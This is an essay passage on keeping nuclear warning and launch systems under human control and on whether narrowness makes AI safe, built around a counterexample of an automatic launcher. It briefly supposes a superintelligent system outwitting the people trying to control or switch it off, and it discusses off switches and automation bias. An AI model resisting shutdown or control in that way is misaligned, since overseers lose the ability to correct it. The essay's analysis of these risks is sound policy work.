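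The group was speaking to members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 4 December 2026 the treaty's 75 members called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. The treaty's members have already given up nuclear weapons, so their declaration adds political pressure but does not restrict any warning or launch system.

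### Keeping the promise and losing control

A government could keep its promise that a human will make the final decision and still leave that person with little control. Suppose software sorts the satellite data, rates the chance of an attack, drafts the briefing and recommends one of the prepared strike plans. The president then has three minutes to say yes or no, and everything he knows about the attack comes from that software.

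Adding more people does not necessarily stop more false alarms. Suppose three officers must all accept a warning before it reaches the president, and each would wrongly accept one false alarm in ten. If they judge from separate evidence and make their mistakes independently, only one false alarm in a thousand reaches the president. But the figure may be close to one in ten if they all rely on the same computer assessment and are fooled by the same things.

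The longer Western formula partly addresses this problem by requiring human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision. But it does not define "critical" or specify how much involvement is enough. An officer who can compare raw satellite data with a radar track counts as involved, but so does one who presses a button to forward whatever appears on his screen. A more useful promise would require that officers have access to data that has not passed through the same software, and enough time to examine it. The American military adopted a rule of this kind for Strategic Air Command's bombers after the alarms of June 1980.

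The promises also leave open when the decision must be made. A leader who switched on an automatic system during a crisis could say that he had himself decided to use nuclear weapons if certain sensors later detected an attack. The American-Chinese wording does not rule this out. The General Assembly's phrase about systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" comes closer to doing so, but a government could still argue that its leader initiated the decision by switching the system on.

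### Why nobody can inspect the software

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that other states can count. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port. New START, which was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces and expired in February 2026, also let inspectors visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. Command software leaves nothing comparable to photograph, because a launch center with a crew of two looks the same whether a launch requires the crew's key or the key is only a backup.

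Letting foreign inspectors read the code would be dangerous, since anyone who understood it could look for ways to block a launch order or fake a warning. Even a government willing to take that risk could not easily prove that the program it had shown was the one in use. Its engineers could install a different program after the inspectors left. If a setting determines whether control is human or automatic, as Perimeter's designers have suggested, the engineers could just change the setting.

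Governments could still exchange some useful evidence. They could describe which steps require a person, let observers watch a simulated alert, or explain how they test software before connecting it to live warning data. The technical talks that the Arms Control Association wants could cover all this without revealing code. A state determined to cheat could fake the demonstration, but a state that had carelessly automated a step might discover the problem while preparing for the talks.

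A country's own auditors can look much further into these systems than outsiders can. In 1981 the General Accounting Office examined NORAD's computers, contracts and test procedures and published many of the faults it found. Congress could order a similar study of whether officers today can check a warning without relying on the software that produced it. The findings would do little to reassure Moscow or Beijing. Neither Russia nor China has an independent legislature or auditor that could publish such a report.

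## Whether the nuclear case refutes the claim that narrow AI is safe

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence treat narrow systems as less dangerous than general ones. Nuclear warning and launch systems are a hard case for that idea, because they do a single job but are linked to weapons that could destroy whole countries.

### Three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from AI that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (being good at those tasks). People have all three, so a machine that had them at the level of top experts could replace people altogether. He wants governments to stop companies from building such machines, at least until someone can guarantee that people would stay in control.

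His rules are lighter for systems that lack one of the three properties. Developers of AI with all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody proved them careless. They could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive (able to do little without a person's involvement).

A system can lack one of the three properties and still be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of an international meeting of researchers, uses the same three properties and suggests making AI more trustworthy by leaving one of them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a superhuman self-driving car, which poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it has so little generality. That is reasonable, but it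 addresses only loss of control, and such a car can still hit a pedestrian.

Aguirre does not claim that such systems are safe. He writes that those with two of the properties will need "major efforts to manage", and compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. He thinks an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He says that any AI governments build into weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, which current AI is not. He also asks for guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do, each with a numerical chance of failure and a reason to believe that number.

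He comes closest to the stronger claim when he writes that the risks of AI tools are "not existential threats to human agency and civilization". But he is writing about tools that stay under meaningful human control, so a computer that could launch missiles by itself would not count as one.

### The counterexample

The claim at issue is that narrowness by itself prevents a system from causing a catastrophe. The argument against it has four premises:

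1. An automatic nuclear launch system is narrow, because it only detects attacks and orders retaliation.
2. It acts without a human decision between the alarm and the launch.
3. Its output launches nuclear forces.
4. Such a launch could end civilization.

If all four are true of one system, then a narrow system could end civilization, and the claim is false.

The system would clearly be narrow. For Aguirre, narrow AI resembles ordinary software in that people can predict the range of things it will do, though not every result. A chess program may find moves nobody expected, but it will only play chess. A launch system that mistook sunlight for missiles and fired would also stay within its predicted range of actions, since its job is to classify signals and send orders.

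The premise about human decisions is the weakest. Perimeter apparently left the launch decision to a crew, although the modernized version may also have an automatic mode, in which people would make their last decision before the alarm. Russia may therefore be able to do what the premise describes, but nobody has shown that it ever has.

A machine's output can almost certainly launch nuclear forces. In Soviet tests, a command rocket's radio signal launched an intercontinental missile from its silo.

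The last premise is only that a launch could end civilization. Whether one would do so depends on how the other country responds and on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which researchers still dispute. The two largest nuclear powers keep enough warheads on high alert for a war that might end civilization.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating evidence for one step of a catastrophe as evidence for every step. They accept that specialized systems can create serious risks, but say this does not show that a moderately capable system could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. To show that, they want a credible path from the first failure to the final outcome. The nuclear case offers an unusually detailed path, from false alarm to launch, war and famine, but people might eventually recover from the resulting collapse.

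### Objections

The counterexample is partly hypothetical, because nobody has shown that any government put a fully automatic launch system into service. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable, but according to the best testimony, a crew kept the final decision.

This would be a strong objection to the claim that a narrow machine has already come close to ending civilization. But if narrowness guarantees safety, then any narrow system that people could realistically build must be safe. The Soviet planners who rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter evidently did not think its narrowness made it safe.

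Another objection is that the computers behind the false alarms were fast but not intelligent. They were not AI by Aguirre's definition, which requires learning from data or experience, because they followed rules written by programmers. Their failures might therefore reveal little about narrow AI.

But if engineers replaced the written rules with a program trained to recognize missile plumes, the new system would be narrow AI with the same task, authority and weapons. It might make fewer mistakes, but each one could still start a war.

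This replacement also exposes a weakness in rules based on the three properties. Under Aguirre's proposed tiers, the developer of a system strong in two properties would have to register it, pass independent audits and submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. A system strong in only one property might need a safety case, depending on its risk and use. If launching missiles counts as a complex action, an automatic launcher that classified signals as well as an expert would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence. A launcher that classified them badly would be strong only in autonomy and could face lighter rules, even though it would be more likely to start a war by mistake.

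Regulators could correct this by considering how a system is used, as Aguirre suggests for virology. His proposed limit on computing power would not help, because it applies to very large AI models, while a simple launch system could run on a 1970s computer. The Future of Life Institute, which published his essay, argues that products with more potential for harm should meet higher standards, and that nobody would want to test nuclear reactors and sandwiches in the same category. But its own tiers also depend on how many of the three properties a system has.

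*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by assessing the consequences of failure separately from capability. It would put a system specialized for defense or controlling critical infrastructure in a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose system. It also raises the tier of systems that run for long periods with authority over external actions, as an automatic launcher would.

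A third objection is that the weapons, not the software, cause the harm. This is true, but a superintelligent program also could not hurt anyone without access to people, networks or machines. If the launch program counts as harmless because the missiles do the killing, a general AI that used laboratories or power grids to kill people would count as harmless too.

Sienicki and Sienicki respond similarly to the remark that AI is just software, arguing that its effects depend on the decisions it informs and the actions it makes possible. They treat a system's abilities, autonomy, resources and delegated authority as separate sources of power. A launch system would have few abilities but enormous authority. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also distinguishes efficacy, roughly an agent's power to affect its environment, from autonomy and generality. An automatic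 launcher is so dangerous because of its efficacy, which is not among Aguirre's three properties.

A faulty launch computer would not try to stop anyone from switching it off. This is an important difference from a superintelligent system, which might outwit the people trying to control it. When NORAD traced its false alarms to a faulty device in June 1980, the device did nothing to hide the fault or prevent a repair.

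An off switch helps only if someone uses it in time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people need enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to intervene. Hammond and colleagues describe a crash on 6 May 2010 in which the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs contributed to the crash, though they probably did not cause it. Trading stopped temporarily during the crash, but a missile cannot be paused in flight.

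A government might disable the off switch to make its threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues observe that this added credibility gives people a reason to hand such commitments to AI. The owners would then be unable to stop the machine, even if it did nothing to resist them.

### Changing the judge and the weapons

People with nuclear weapons are dangerous even without automation, and a machine might avoid some of their mistakes. To find out how much of the danger comes from the machine, we can keep the weapons the same and change whether a person or a machine judges the alarm, then give the same machine something else to control.

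Suppose, using invented figures, that a convincing false alarm occurs once every 20 years on average, and that the president would launch in one out of 300 such cases. A mistaken launch would then happen once every 6,000 years on average. If a machine replaced the president and launched every time, a mistaken launch would happen every 20 years on average, or 300 times as often. If the president would have launched in one case out of three, the machine would make mistaken launches only three times as frequent.

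If the same machine sounded a siren instead of launching missiles, it would be just as narrow, autonomous and unreliable, but its mistakes would no longer start wars.

| Who or what judges the alarm | What the judge controls | Average time between mistakes | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president who launches in one case out of 300 | Nuclear forces | 6,000 years | Probably nuclear war |
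| A machine that always acts | Nuclear forces | 20 years | Probably nuclear war |
| The same machine | A siren | 20 years | Fear and disruption |

Replacing the president with a machine changes how often mistakes happen. The harm a mistake does depends on whether the system launches missiles or sounds a siren. The machine is equally narrow in either case, so its narrowness cannot be what limits the harm.

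A machine would not always be worse than a president. Suppose it launched only if sensors detected nuclear explosions and every link to the leaders had failed, which are Perimeter's conditions, and that it launched by mistake once in 10,000 years. It would start fewer mistaken wars than the president in the table. The improvement would come from requiring stronger evidence, so a president who waited for explosions before launching would be safer too.

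In the American warning system of 1980, computers raised the alarm and people decided what to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "actuation-limited" for the safety claim that a system cannot directly command equipment. That claim can be true of a warning computer and still leave a serious risk, because a president with a few minutes to decide may act on a false report. Hammond and colleagues similarly write that a human in the loop does not guarantee control, partly because of automation bias.

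Narrowness can also make mistakes more likely. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A program built to detect rocket plumes would lack that knowledge of war unless its designers had included it. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs a broad understanding of the world to be reliable enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. A more general system might detect that an alarm made no strategic sense, but it would also be harder to predict and might make mistaken inferences about the enemy, which a plume detector could not.

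### The claim that fails and the claim that survives

The nuclear case refutes the strong claim that narrowness limits how much harm a system can do, because a launch computer's one task could be enough to end civilization. Narrowness does limit the kinds of harm. A launch computer will not design a virus or empty bank accounts, so engineers can concentrate on the ways its one task might go wrong.

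A weaker claim is that people can keep narrow systems safe with suitable controls. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a narrow AI that takes actions might be safe to operate if its limited abilities make loss of control unlikely enough, and that developers can restrict it further by limiting its actions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that simpler systems may be a better choice than general AI for many safety-critical uses, because engineers can analyze and control them more easily. It also argues that no AI model can be safe in isolation, so safety depends on the equipment and people around the model.

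The counterexample does not refute this weaker claim, because the system it describes lacks one of the most important controls, a person who can refuse to launch. The history of nuclear warning gives the claim some support, since American and Soviet officers used narrow warning computers for decades and caught every known false alarm, although they were sometimes lucky in the kind of alarm they faced.

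Better narrow systems might also reduce the danger. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could greatly lower the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. It also suggests that leaders publicly pledge not to use AI in launch decisions. The two proposals are compatible because a program can help people assess a warning without having the authority to act on it.

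The weaker claim is much harder to defend for a system with authority to launch. Aguirre asks for a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can estimate a self-driving car's crash rate because a large fleet makes many trips, and society can survive the crashes. By the earlier estimate, testing an automatic launcher on real alarms could take about 3,000 years, and simulated alarms might leave out the kinds of error that would occur in a real crisis.
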